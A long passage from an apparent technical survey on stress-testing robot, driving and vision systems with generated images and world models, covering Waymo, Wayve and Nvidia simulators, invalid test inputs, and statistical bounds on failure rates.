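Of these studies, only the one with Veo was designed to find dangerous behaviour, while the others mostly compare policies on ordinary tasks. However, several parts of an adaptive search already exist. RoboWorld's points for progress could serve as a rough robustness score, since they separate a near miss from a complete failure. The disturbances could be edits to the scene or changes to the instruction. At RoboWorld's speed, a search with 5,000 runs would take about 120 hours on one graphics processor.

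Awarding points for progress would not work for every requirement. The robot that touched a person's hand may well have been making good progress towards the red block. A search for such accidents would need a different score, such as the smallest distance between the gripper and the hand, which a program would have to measure reliably in generated video.

None of the studies has a disturbance model either. Nobody has estimated how often a robot will find scissors on a laptop or a hand beside a block, so a search could find failures but not identify the most likely ones.

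Testers would also need to repeat some of the runs on a real robot, using props where the scene is dangerous. They would have to include some runs that looked safe, because repeating only the reported failures would expose false alarms but miss real failures that the video showed as successes.

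## What do self-driving developers use generated scenes for, and what have they shown?

Robot researchers have mostly used generated video to compare policies. Self-driving developers have a stronger reason to search it for failures, because staging a dangerous scene on a real road puts people at risk. Several companies now have world models for driving, but their announcements often run together four different uses:

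- **Training:** the driving system learns from generated scenes as well as recorded ones.
- **Changed replay:** a developer starts from a recorded event, gives the car a different action and sees what follows.
- **Hand-written scenes:** an engineer describes something rare, such as a flood, and the model generates it.
- **Automatic search:** a program uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next scene, looking for failures.

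Adaptive stress testing belongs to the last group. Altered replays and hand-written scenes can also expose failures, but only ones close to events that a car has recorded or an engineer has imagined. Training on generated scenes does not test a system, and passing those same scenes afterward is weak evidence of how well it drives. The survey by Wu and colleagues also treats data generation, policy training and policy evaluation as separate applications of world models.

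### Waymo and Wayve

Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive environments. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce the camera images and lidar data (laser measurements of distance) that its cars would record. The company argues that a model trained only on its fleet's recordings would be limited to situations the fleet has encountered, whereas Genie 3 was trained on a much broader set of videos.

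Engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can specify driving actions that send the car down a different route from the one recorded. They can use a scene layout to set the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. They can also use text to change the weather or time of day, or to describe a new scene. Examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

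Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) presented the model as a source of training scenarios. Waymo also calls the result "a more rigorous safety benchmark". However, The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The videos show that the model can generate unusual scenes, but not how often Waymo's driving system handles them badly.

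Some of these scenes would also be difficult to check. If the fleet has never encountered an elephant, Waymo has no lidar recording of one to compare with the generated data. The most spectacular examples would have very little weight in a realistic disturbance model. A broken-down truck facing the wrong way, another of Waymo's examples, is a more likely hazard and is easier to stage on a test track.

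The British company Wayve launched a model called GAIA-3 in December 2025. According to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025), Wayve designed it to evaluate end-to-end driving systems, in which a learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. EVMagz reports that GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor, and generates "what-if" versions of dangerous situations.

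The published evidence for GAIA-3 is thin. EVMagz mentions internal tests in which it matched real driving more closely. It also mentions DriveSafeSim, a project with the University of Warwick on whether such models can support formal safety evaluation. Wayve released a successor, GAIA-4, in August 2026. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes GAIA-4 as a closed-loop simulator in which chosen vehicles can react to the tested car while the rest of the scene follows a recording.

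### How Nvidia checked OmniDreams

Nvidia has published much more detail. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model trained on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. It supplies the camera images for AlpaSim, an open-source driving simulator. AlpaSim tracks where everything is and draws a simplified scene, with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles. OmniDreams generates realistic video from this drawing, a text prompt, a starting image and its own recent frames. The driving policy uses the video to choose a path, AlpaSim moves the car, and the loop repeats.

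AlpaSim tracks the vehicles' positions, so a program can detect a collision directly. This is an advantage over the robot tests, where a person or a language model had to judge the outcome from the video. AlpaSim's video can still mislead the policy, for instance by showing a car slightly to one side of its true position.

To validate OmniDreams, Nvidia compared it with NuRec, AlpaSim's usual source of images, which reconstructs recorded scenes in three dimensions. Four driving policies each ran for 20 seconds in 501 scenes. Both sources of images produced the same ranking of the policies by how often they collided or left the road. In its paper, Nvidia calls this "direct evidence" that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world.

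That claim goes too far, because the reference was another simulator, not real drives. Nvidia counted an incident only if the car was within 4 metres of the originally recorded path, reasoning that NuRec stays close to reality near that path. This makes the reference more trustworthy but leaves out crashes that happen after a car has strayed further, which a stress tester would particularly want to see.

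The ranking was also fairly easy to reproduce. Three of the four policies were versions of the same model, Alpamayo 1.5, with four, two or one cameras, and they did worse with fewer cameras. The fourth, which did best, was built by Nvidia from OmniDreams itself. A random ordering of four policies would be right one time in 24.

Nvidia examined larger departures from the recorded path by measuring how much the videos differed statistically from real ones. NuRec's videos got much worse as the car moved farther from the path, while OmniDreams's changed far less. This supports using a generator where reconstruction works poorly, but the measure only assesses how the videos look.

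OmniDreams videos also become less realistic as they run. In a separate test with 20-second runs, the difference from real video nearly tripled, from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. A failure late in a run therefore needs more checking than one near the start.

Timing could also cause false failures. In the comparison with NuRec, OmniDreams generated 16 frames at once, so a policy could change its plan only every 533 milliseconds. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 7.4 metres in that time. If a child ran out just after the policy had set its path, the simulated car could not respond until the next batch of frames, even if the same policy would have braked sooner in a real vehicle.

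Developers can edit a scene through the text prompt, the starting image or the layout. At first, OmniDreams often produced visual flaws and inconsistent motion when developers added an unusual object, such as an animal, only to the starting image, because the simplified drawing had no box for the object and so contradicted the image. Nvidia trained another version with some of the boxes for moving objects randomly removed, so that it learned to infer the objects' motion from earlier frames. The paper illustrates the improvement with examples.

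### When other cars react

In a simple replay, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. Baidu made this point in November 2026 when it presented its world model, Apollo World. In the example reported in Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), new software changes lanes a second earlier than the old version did. Real drivers would adjust, but the recorded vehicles don't, so the test is no longer valid.

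One of Nvidia's results may reflect this problem. In a separate test over 574 scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 collided in 6.9 per cent of runs, with rear collisions in 5.3 per cent of all runs. Rear collisions would be expected if the cars behind kept to their recorded speeds when the tested car slowed down. The policy could also have braked unnecessarily, so the cause is unclear from these figures alone.

Seo and colleagues at Nvidia developed BirdDreams to try to make the other cars react. From a single camera image, the model generates two matching videos, a realistic one from the driver's viewpoint and one from above that shows roads and vehicles as simple shapes. In the overhead view, vehicles rarely hide each other and a given number of pixels always represents the same distance. The two halves of the model exchange information during generation, so the motion in the overhead view helps guide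 the realistic video.

The tester can give BirdDreams a path for the car to follow. Seo and colleagues reconstructed the car's motion from the generated video and compared it with the motion in the real recording. On Nvidia's own dataset, the average position error was 3.83, compared with 5.88 for a version of OmniDreams that generated only the driver's view. If the reconstruction has the right scale, these figures are in metres, and even the smaller error is about the width of a traffic lane. Some of that error may come from the reconstruction.

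Twenty-five people each compared 15 pairs of videos, with one video in each pair from BirdDreams and one from OmniDreams, to judge how realistic the other vehicles were. In these videos, the tested car departed from its recorded path. Both models were given the same road map but not the other vehicles' movements. People found the vehicles more realistic in the BirdDreams video in 57 per cent of comparisons and in the OmniDreams video in 24 per cent, and the rest were ties.

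They also marked what was wrong with the video they liked less. They complained about missing reactions in almost half of the comparisons that BirdDreams lost. Those complaints made up 11 per cent of all comparisons, against 19 per cent for OmniDreams, but these shares also depend on how often each model lost, because people criticised only the video they liked less. Realistic behaviour can also be wrong for a particular scene, since nobody knows how the drivers in the recording would have responded to a different manoeuvre.

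In one pair of BirdDreams videos with the same starting image and path, changing the random seed turned a collision into a safe drive. A search could choose the seeds, as Lee and colleagues did with the ACAS X simulator. It would find plausible ways for other drivers to cause a crash, but could not rank them by likelihood without a disturbance model. Seo and colleagues did not put a driving policy in the loop, so BirdDreams has not yet been shown to rank policies or predict their failures.

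### Who has documented an automatic search

Waabi claims the fourth use most clearly. It lists creating scenarios that stress-test its driving system "automatically and at scale" as one of four core capabilities of its simulator, Waabi World. In that description, Waabi doesn't say how it searches for such scenarios or what failures it has found.

In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai writes that closed-loop simulation lets the company "discover and test" some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them. He also describes the Waymo Critic, an AI system that detects unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving on the road and across tens of billions of simulated miles.

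A critic like this could supply the robustness score for a search if it also graded near misses. Thirumalai's account of simulation and the Critic documents automatic detection of bad driving. It gives no rule for choosing the next scene, so it doesn't document an automatic search for the causes of that driving.

Nvidia's work on OmniDreams and BirdDreams demonstrates altered replays and scenes that people edit. The diffusion study of an intersection used an automatic search, but it varied measurement errors and generated no images.

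The University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Tsinghua University developed World Engine, a research system for testing driving systems and training them further. It finds dangerous moments in driving logs, rebuilds them as interactive scenes and varies the traffic, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column on world models and roadworks. Because World Engine starts from recorded events, it is better suited to exploring known dangers than to discovering unfamiliar ones.

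### The 2026 recalls

Two recalls in 2026 showed that Waymo's cars in service could still mishandle common hazards. DoNews reports that in May the company recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could not avoid flooded parts of the road. In late June it recalled 3,871 because some might drive into a closed construction zone on a high-speed road and continue at speed.

Waymo's February announcement, three months before the first recall, included a flooded street among its generated examples. This does not show that the world model was at fault, because the announcement does not establish whether Waymo had tested its driving system on generated floods, or with what results. The generated scene, a submerged cul-de-sac, may also be very different from the flooded roads that led to the recall.

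The construction-zone recall had two possible causes: the car might fail to recognise that the road was closed, or it might wrongly give priority to avoiding another hazard. DoNews points out that the first is mainly a fault in perception and the second a fault in planning, although the result looks the same. More realistic pictures of traffic cones might expose the perception fault, but a test for the planning fault would need to combine the closure with another hazard, such as a fast vehicle alongside.

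DoNews makes a similar argument about rare events in general. A driving system trained on every element of a scene may still fail when speed, traffic and temporary signs combine in a new way. Searching through combinations of ordinary conditions would therefore probably reveal more about how the system handles roadworks than testing a longer list of exotic scenes.

Developers also need to test repairs widely. DoNews cites research from Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan in which safety training improved a driving system in some scenarios but made it worse in others. A developer who fixed the construction-zone fault and retested only construction zones could miss new failures elsewhere.

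### What regulators require of a simulator

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows manufacturers to use simulation in their safety case, particularly for situations that are hard to create on a track or road. They must show that the simulator is valid for the scenario concerned and that its results correlate with physical tests.

EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, sets out how to assess a simulator's credibility. The assessment covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, whether its users have the right training, and whether it suits its purpose. It also includes sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the results change when the inputs change.

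Neither regulation has separate requirements for simulators that learn from video. The general requirements still apply, but some are harder to meet with a world model. An engineer can inspect a conventional simulator's equation for a braking car, but a world model has no such equation, so the developer would have to compare many generated stops with real ones. Sensitivity analysis would also have to include the random seed, since changing the seed alone can determine whether a BirdDreams run ends in a crash.

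The hardest requirement to meet is that the simulator be valid for the scenario being tested. Nvidia's comparison covered ordinary recorded drives, so it would not be enough to justify a test in a generated flood. To check the simulator on floods, a developer could lay shallow water across a test track, drive through it, and generate the same runs from the same starting images. The closed construction zone would be even easier to stage, because it needs only cones, signs and a few other vehicles.

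## Is a failure on a generated image a real failure?

A developer can stage a closed road or a shallow flood, but not every scene in which a search reports a failure. An engineer needs other ways to judge whether a failure is worth repairing. It can be false for any of four reasons:

- the image could not occur;
- the edit changed the correct answer;
- the tested model reacted to a trace of the generator and not to the intended change;
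- the wrong output would make no difference to the whole system.

### Images that could not occur

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people to judge images from five test generators. The images came from three tasks: handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Every image had made a classifier give an unexpected answer. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or said it belonged to none.

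People accepted most of the images. They accepted 81 to 100 per cent of the handwritten digits, depending on the generator, and 61 to 96 per cent of the house numbers. The lowest share for photographs was 60 per cent, for the latent search SINVAD with a large GAN. Some of its "pizzas" were patchworks of unrelated textures, and a classifier's answer to such a picture doesn't show how it handles pizzas.

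The two judges agreed on at least 93 per cent of the handwritten digits from each generator, but on only 68 to 76 per cent of the house numbers and half of SINVAD's pizza images. Riccio and Tonella left out the images on which the judges disagreed. Those were probably the more ambiguous ones, so the shares above may be too high.

In this study, an image is valid if a person can confidently assign it a class, even if no camera could have recorded it. Riccio and Tonella point out that a digitally altered dog can look extremely unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. Images from the runway generator might also be valid despite their artefacts, as long as a person could still make out the centreline.

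### Edits that change the correct answer

People accepted 90 per cent of SINVAD's house numbers as valid, but only 9 per cent of the accepted images still showed a 5, the digit they had all started as. The search had changed one image into what people read as a 1, so the classifier was right to stop reading it as a 5. Of SINVAD's 100 reported failures on house numbers, no more than about six were clearly mistakes by the classifier. Across all five generators, an average of 38 per cent of the valid house numbers kept their original digit.

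More powerful generators have reduced this problem for some kinds of image. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same genetic search with variational autoencoders, GANs and a diffusion model, and had 364 people judge the results. These are some of the figures for the diffusion model. The starting step is the size of the random changes that the search first makes to the latent values:

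| Images | Starting step | Reported failures | Both judges found valid | Valid and still the original class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | small | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| House numbers | large | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | large | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | large | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | large | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The share of reported failures that an engineer could use therefore ranges from 4 to 86 per cent for the same generator and search. A recognisable image may no longer show the right object. Both judges accepted 94 per cent of the teddy bear images as pictures of real objects, but only about half still showed a teddy bear. This may be partly because Maryam and colleagues lowered the strength of the written prompt from 3.5 to 1.4 during the search, which ties the image less closely to the prompt.

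An edit can also make the intended change correctly but alter something else. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) describes this problem in chest X-rays. Pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, often occurs together with an enlarged heart or a partly collapsed lung. An editing model trained on hospital images may add one or both of these when told to add fluid. A model that then reports an enlarged heart may be right. A check that measures only whether the fluid appeared would pass the edit, so *Beyond Target Scores* also measures changes in features that should have stayed the same.

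*RadEdit* (2023), a method for stress testing medical image models, uses masks to stop an edit from altering such correlated features. A mask marks which parts of an image may change. In its simplest form, with m equal to 1 inside the permitted area and 0 outside it, the result is

m × edited image + (1 − m) × original image.

A mask confines an edit to one area and leaves everything outside it unchanged. This works well for an object in one place, but it can't separate overlapping features and is little help with a change to the whole picture, such as nightfall. A mask can also prevent changes that ought to happen. If an editor adds rain to a street but a mask keeps the road dry, the image shows something that could not occur. Similarly, *Beyond Target Scores* notes that some unrequested changes in an X-ray are medically plausible.

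One way to check an editing method is to use it on a classifier with a known weakness. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) creates such a classifier using pictures of fireboats and lifeboats. A classifier trained on the ordinary pictures was at least 99.6 per cent accurate, so the researchers introduced a weakness by training only on fireboats in which an automatic detector found a water jet and lifeboats in which it found none. The test pictures still include fireboats without jets. A tester can then see whether changing only the jet changes the classifier's answer, and whether an edit meant to change only the jet also alters the boat.

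### Traces of the generator

Even when an edited image is plausible and its expected answer is correct, the tested model may be reacting to something people don't notice, such as an unusual texture around the edit. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a control experiment on real photographs to try to rule this out.

SABRE builds tests for vision-language models. A language model, GPT-5.4, writes a description of each image, a question about it, and the answer, and image models then generate or edit the picture. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, tries to answer the question. SABRE discards the questions Gemini answers correctly, and people check the rest.

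The main set has 600 images and 1,000 questions, most of which conflict with common expectations. In some, the model must count the parts of a familiar object that has the wrong number of them, such as a chair with five legs. Others replace an ordinary object with an unlikely one, give an object a strange material, or ask about something hidden. Six recent models scored between 17.8 and 31.3 per cent overall, although several had their reasoning modes switched off.

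Low scores on the counting questions could mean that a model defaults to four when asked how many legs a chair has, or that it has trouble with generated images of chairs. To find out which, Lan and colleagues applied the same editing and scoring to 20 real photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 6 of the 20 correctly (30 per cent), compared with 26 of 100 generated images. Lan and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that generator artefacts are not the main reason the questions are hard.

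Twenty photographs are too few to support this. A score of 6 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 15 to 52 per cent, and a score of 26 out of 100 with a true accuracy of about 18 to 35 per cent. The two results are compatible with Gemini being anywhere from 14 percentage points worse on photographs than on generated images to 27 points better. If it were 27 points better, generator artefacts would account for a large part of the difficulty. Estimating the difference to within 10 points would require about 155 images of each kind.

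A larger sample would not fix the design, because an image editor had also altered the real photographs. In both groups, a model drew the part that Gemini had to count, so the experiment compares generated backgrounds with photographed ones. If the editor draws a fifth leg with a strange texture, that texture would appear in the real photographs too.

The filter makes the result even harder to interpret, because it kept only generated questions that Gemini had already answered wrongly. (Gemini later got 26 of them right, perhaps because reviewers had repaired some images or corrected some answers.) Lan and colleagues do not say whether the 20 photographs had to pass the same filter. If they did, we would expect low scores in both groups, whatever caused the errors.

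A better control could also help explain another of SABRE's results. In one part of the test, the editor replaces an expected object with an unlikely one, for example by swapping a roll of masking tape in a warehouse for a bagel. Gemini usually detected the new object (86 per cent correct), but in all 100 edited images it failed to detect that the old one was gone. The filter had selected cases that Gemini got wrong, but the other five models also did badly, with 3 to 33 per cent correct. The models may rely on what warehouses usually contain, or the editor may leave faint remains of the tape that reviewers missed. A tester could easily settle this by photographing a shelf with a roll of tape on it, then swapping the tape for a bagel and photographing it again.

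### Wrong outputs that do no harm

A model can give a plainly wrong answer on a realistic generated image without putting anyone in danger. *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) studied a simulated car that steers from camera images as it passes a billboard. The right pattern on the billboard can make the network steer the wrong way on a single image. As with the taxiing aircraft, one mistake has little effect on its own, because the car limits how quickly its steering angle can change and processes dozens of new images every second. At 30 images per second and 50 kilometres per hour, the car travels less than half a metre between images.

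Earlier methods used one billboard pattern, designed for many images recorded along a drive, to make the mistake last. But the pattern tends to stop working once it pushes the car off the recorded path, because the car then sees the billboard from positions the recorded images don't cover.

DeepManeuver updates the pattern, η, as the simulated car moves. At each step it records the new view and chooses a target steering angle that would take the car further off course. It then adjusts η to make this sum as small as possible:

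L₁(N(current image + η), target angle) + Σ L₂(N(earlier image + η), angle steered then)

Here N is the steering network, and L₁ and L₂ measure the difference between two angles. The first term pushes the car further off course. The second keeps the network's earlier responses unchanged, because the finished billboard has to work from the beginning of the drive. If the new pattern would have steered the car differently three steps ago, the car would not have reached its current position. On average, DeepManeuver was 20.7 percentage points more effective than earlier techniques at forcing the car into a chosen manoeuvre.

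A failure on one driving image is therefore only a reason to run a closed-loop test. Models that answer questions can't be tested in a closed loop, so the tester has to decide which mistakes matter, as Sorokin and Friedl did by weighting their questions.

### Why a search collects false failures

Maryam and colleagues used a search that scores each image by the classifier's confidence in the original class minus its highest confidence in any other class. The search succeeds when the score falls below zero. The score falls if the classifier misreads a 5, but it also falls if the generator turns the 5 into a 6 and the classifier reads it correctly. When a classifier is good at reading digits, changing the digit is often the easier way to lower the score.

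The search also doubles the size of its random changes after each round without progress. Ten such rounds in a row would increase the size from its starting value of a ten-thousandth of the latent range to about a tenth. Images that the classifier handles well therefore receive the largest changes, which are more likely to alter what the picture shows.

For house numbers, moving from the small to the large starting step raised reported failures from 66 to 95 but cut usable ones from 15 to 4, so a developer who counted only reported failures would have chosen the worse setting. For small photographs, however, the same change raised usable failures from 29 to 37, and Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps reduced validity overall.

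Even a simple filter that keeps only failures has a similar effect. For SABRE's object-replacement test, Lan and colleagues roughly estimate that 50 of every 100 candidates pass the filter. Reviewers accept 30 of these, repair 10 and reject 10. If Gemini failed on every faulty candidate, the 20 repaired or rejected candidates would make up 20 per cent of all candidates but 40 per cent of the reported failures. As with the generated robot videos, the share would be higher for a model that made fewer real mistakes.

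### Automatic filters and limits on the generator

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic filters, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the filter rejects any image whose reconstruction isn't close enough to the original. Riccio and Tonella report that the filters matched people's judgements 78 per cent of the time on average, which they describe as a good match.

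The detailed results are much less encouraging. The two judges agreed on 914 images, accepting 819 and rejecting 95. A filter that accepted every image would therefore have matched them 90 per cent of the time, but SelfOracle matched them on 81 per cent and DAIV on 70 per cent.

SelfOracle caught 29 of the 95 invalid images, and all 29 were house numbers generated by DeepJanus. DeepJanus draws house numbers as black-and-white outlines, and SelfOracle rejected nearly all of them, including 46 that people could read. It accepted every invalid image from the other generators, partly because Riccio and Tonella had set it to reject only about one ordinary image in 10,000. The pizza patchworks passed because they consist of textures found in real photographs, and SelfOracle does not check whether those textures form an object.

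The valid images that a filter rejects may be the most useful ones for stress testing. One generator, DeepXplore, often gave handwritten digits a background that was not fully black. People could read 75 of these digits, but the filter SelfOracle rejected 60 because every training image has a black background. A classifier that fails on a grey background has a real weakness, and this filter would have removed most of the images that could reveal it. A filter trained only on dry roads could likewise reject valid images of flooded ones.

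Testers can also limit the generator itself. Maryam and colleagues kept every latent value within the range they had observed for that generator, and found in early trials that this was essential for valid images. The results in their table were produced with this limit in place, and digits still turned into other digits.

A stricter limit is truncation, which moves the latent values w towards their average, w̄:

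w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ to 1 applies no truncation, and smaller values give more typical images. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried several values of ψ in a GAN-based search. For each setting, people checked 25 images that had already passed an automatic screen. For handwritten digits, they accepted 11 without truncation and 20 with ψ at 0.6. For small photographs, the number rose from 13 to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

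Truncation also made the accepted digits about a fifth less varied, and it affects the rarest images most. Suppose a latent value follows a bell curve, and a hazard appears only when the value is at least three standard deviations from the average. Without truncation, this happens about once in 370 images. With ψ at 0.6, the original value has to be at least five standard deviations from the average, which happens about once in 1.7 million images. The hazard is still possible, but a tester would almost never see it.

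Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ only as far as each starting image needed. For handwritten digits, people accepted 15 of 25 images, and these were more varied than those produced without truncation. The method needed 161 starting images instead of 504. It brought no improvement for small photographs, where people accepted 13 of 25.

### Human review and real scenes

People are better than these filters at spotting nonsensical pictures and failed edits. The time required is also manageable. Lan and colleagues estimate that checking 50 of SABRE's cases takes 25 to 50 minutes. Two reviewers per image are better than one. Weissl and colleagues treat agreement between judges as a result in its own right, because low agreement can mean either careless answers or images that nobody can interpret.

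Reviewers can also repair faulty images instead of discarding them. In SABRE, the reviewer draws a box around the fault, an image model redraws only that area, and a soft-edged mask blends the result into the picture. When 20 people compared four repair methods, this one won 374 of 400 votes, while editing the whole image won 16. The votes suggest that the repairs look natural to people, but a vision-language model might still notice them, so human review offers little protection against traces left by the generator.

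Repeating a test with real objects, as the Gemini Robotics team did with its scissors and laptop, removes the generator. Sorokin and Friedl needed up to six hours to rebuild their 53 rendered scenes in a car, or about seven minutes per scene. They chose the scenes at random from passing and failing tests, so the comparison could reveal both false alarms and failures the renderings had missed. Three people who had not worked on the system confirmed that all the real scenes matched the rendered ones.

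For 11 per cent of individual answers, BMW's prototype was right on one version and wrong on the other, but the rendering did not necessarily cause these disagreements. The prototype was only a little over 90 per cent consistent when given the same image repeatedly, although Sorokin and Friedl reduced this inconsistency by running each image three times and taking the most common answer. Many of the disagreements involved luggage partly hidden behind a seat, or a black seat belt over a black shirt.

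Sorokin and Friedl also tried making the renderings look more like photographs by transferring the colours and texture of one real picture to them. Agreement rose by 2.6 per cent. They suggest this may be because objects that were hard to see in the real car had become hard to see in the renderings too, so failures that had appeared only in the real car would also appear in the test.

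## What may be concluded about the failure rate?

Once engineers have reproduced a failure with real objects, they know the system has a weakness. If a search finds no failures, they learn much less, because the system may still fail on inputs the search didn't cover.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system in simulation. A car cut in front of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. In 2,000 runs with random noise, the truck never hit the car. They then trained adaptive stress testing (AST) and the diffusion method DiFS on 1,000 runs each. In 300 further runs per method, AST caused a collision in 94.6 per cent and DiFS in about 3 per cent.

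A badly tuned search could have made the truck look much safer. In preliminary trials, raising AST's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 reduced the share of runs with a collision from 96 to 3 per cent, although the truck's software was the same. As with ACAS X, these percentages do not estimate how often the system would fail in use.

### Counting runs without a failure

Random runs do limit the failure rate, even when nothing goes wrong. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05:

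(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

For the truck, 2,000 runs without a collision give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.15 per cent, or about one in 670. Claiming a rate below one in a million requires about three million runs without a failure. With one failure in n runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would require about 4.7 million runs. All the runs must use the same version of the system and draw their disturbances from the disturbance model, p(x).

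The truck's random runs took about 47 seconds each. Warner and colleagues give a price of $1.20 an hour for a cloud processor, so three million runs would cost about $47,000. A company could afford that to test one manoeuvre in simulation, but it could hardly stage three million cut-ins with a real truck.

Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the number of runs needed to measure a failure rate p as roughly 1/(pε²), where ε is the acceptable relative error. For a rate of one in a million and an error of 10 per cent, that is 100 million runs.

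### Making failures more common

With importance sampling, testers need fewer runs because they draw disturbances from a distribution q(x) under which failures are common. The weighted failures from N runs then give an estimate of the rate:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the failing runs

Suppose a hazard occurs in one drive in 10,000 and the system fails in 40 per cent of those drives, so the failure rate is 40 in a million. A tester puts the hazard into half of 1,000 simulated runs. Each hazard run has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 200 of them fail, so the estimate is 200 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again 40 in a million. A thousand random runs would most likely have produced no failures.

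A search that finds no failures is informative only about the conditions it sampled heavily. If all 500 hazard runs had passed, the system would fail in at most 0.6 per cent of drives with the hazard. Weighted by how rarely the hazard occurs, those failures would add less than one in a million to the overall rate. The 500 runs without the hazard would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent in the rest of driving.

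O'Kelly and colleagues used importance sampling to test a driving system that reads camera images from a simulated highway. They estimated p(x) from recorded traffic by training models to imitate human drivers, then varied the drivers' behaviour and the vehicles' starting positions and speeds. The search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. They note that the resulting probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate p(x) from data. Testers can do this for drivers' behaviour by using traffic records, but a generator's latent likelihoods do not show how often a camera would record each image.

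Warner and colleagues avoided measuring the truck's sensors by treating p(x) as a specification. They argue that a sensor whose errors are no larger than the specification allows should be at least as safe as the simulated one. But the simulated noise varies independently from step to step, so much of it averages out. A real sensor could stay within the limit at every step and still report the car as half a metre farther away than it is throughout the manoeuvre. The specification would also have to limit how long errors last.

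The estimate can also be wrong without warning. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test with three failure regions in which an existing method missed the third and so gave too low a rate. Repeating the calculation may not expose such an error. The latent search by Kruse and colleagues greatly underestimated the F-16's failure rate, yet its relative error varied by only about 0.1 percentage points over 20 repetitions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of samples, but such a guarantee cannot correct a wrong p(x).

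### The gap between generated and real inputs

A generator adds an error that more runs cannot remove. Let P be the distribution of real inputs, Q the distribution of generated ones, and F the set of inputs on which the system fails. The total variation distance between P and Q, written d, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. F is one such set, so

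|P(F) − Q(F)| ≤ d

If d is 0.01 and the true failure rate is one in a million, the rate on generated inputs may be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. Likewise, a tester who measures a rate of one in a million on generated inputs cannot rule out a true rate of about one in a hundred.

A small flaw in the generator can hide all of a system's real failures or cause all the failures a tester sees. Suppose 1 per cent of real road images show wet leaves, and the generator draws dry asphalt instead but is otherwise perfect. If the system always fails on wet leaves and nowhere else, it fails on 1 per cent of real images and no generated ones. If the generator instead adds a harmful artefact to 1 per cent of its images, the tester sees a 1 per cent failure rate, though the system may never fail on real images.

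Importance weights can correct for how a tester searched the latent variables, but not for the difference between Q and P. The tester knows how often the generator would normally draw each latent value and how often the search drew it, so weighting each result by the ratio of the first to the second gives an estimate of Q(F). Correcting from Q to P would require the probability that a camera records each image, which nobody knows. If the generator never draws wet leaves, there are also no images of them to reweight.

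In a closed loop, the gap can grow with every step. If the distribution of the next image is always within 0.01 of the real one, the distributions of whole 20-step runs can differ by as much as 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent.

To guarantee a failure rate near one in a million, d would have to be about that small. Checking this from recordings would take millions of real images, because a one-in-a-million scene could easily be missing from a smaller collection. The semi-probabilistic proofs replace d with an assumption about the nearest generated image, but even then they could certify at most 97 per cent safety with 2,000 starting states.

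The inequality describes the worst case. Many flaws in a generator don't affect whether the system fails, so the two rates may be much closer than d allows. Only a comparison with real results can show whether they are.

### Why image-quality scores do not bound the gap

Developers often report the Fréchet inception distance. A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the distance measures how much the averages and covariances of these numbers differ between real and generated images. A low score means that the two collections are similar in these respects.

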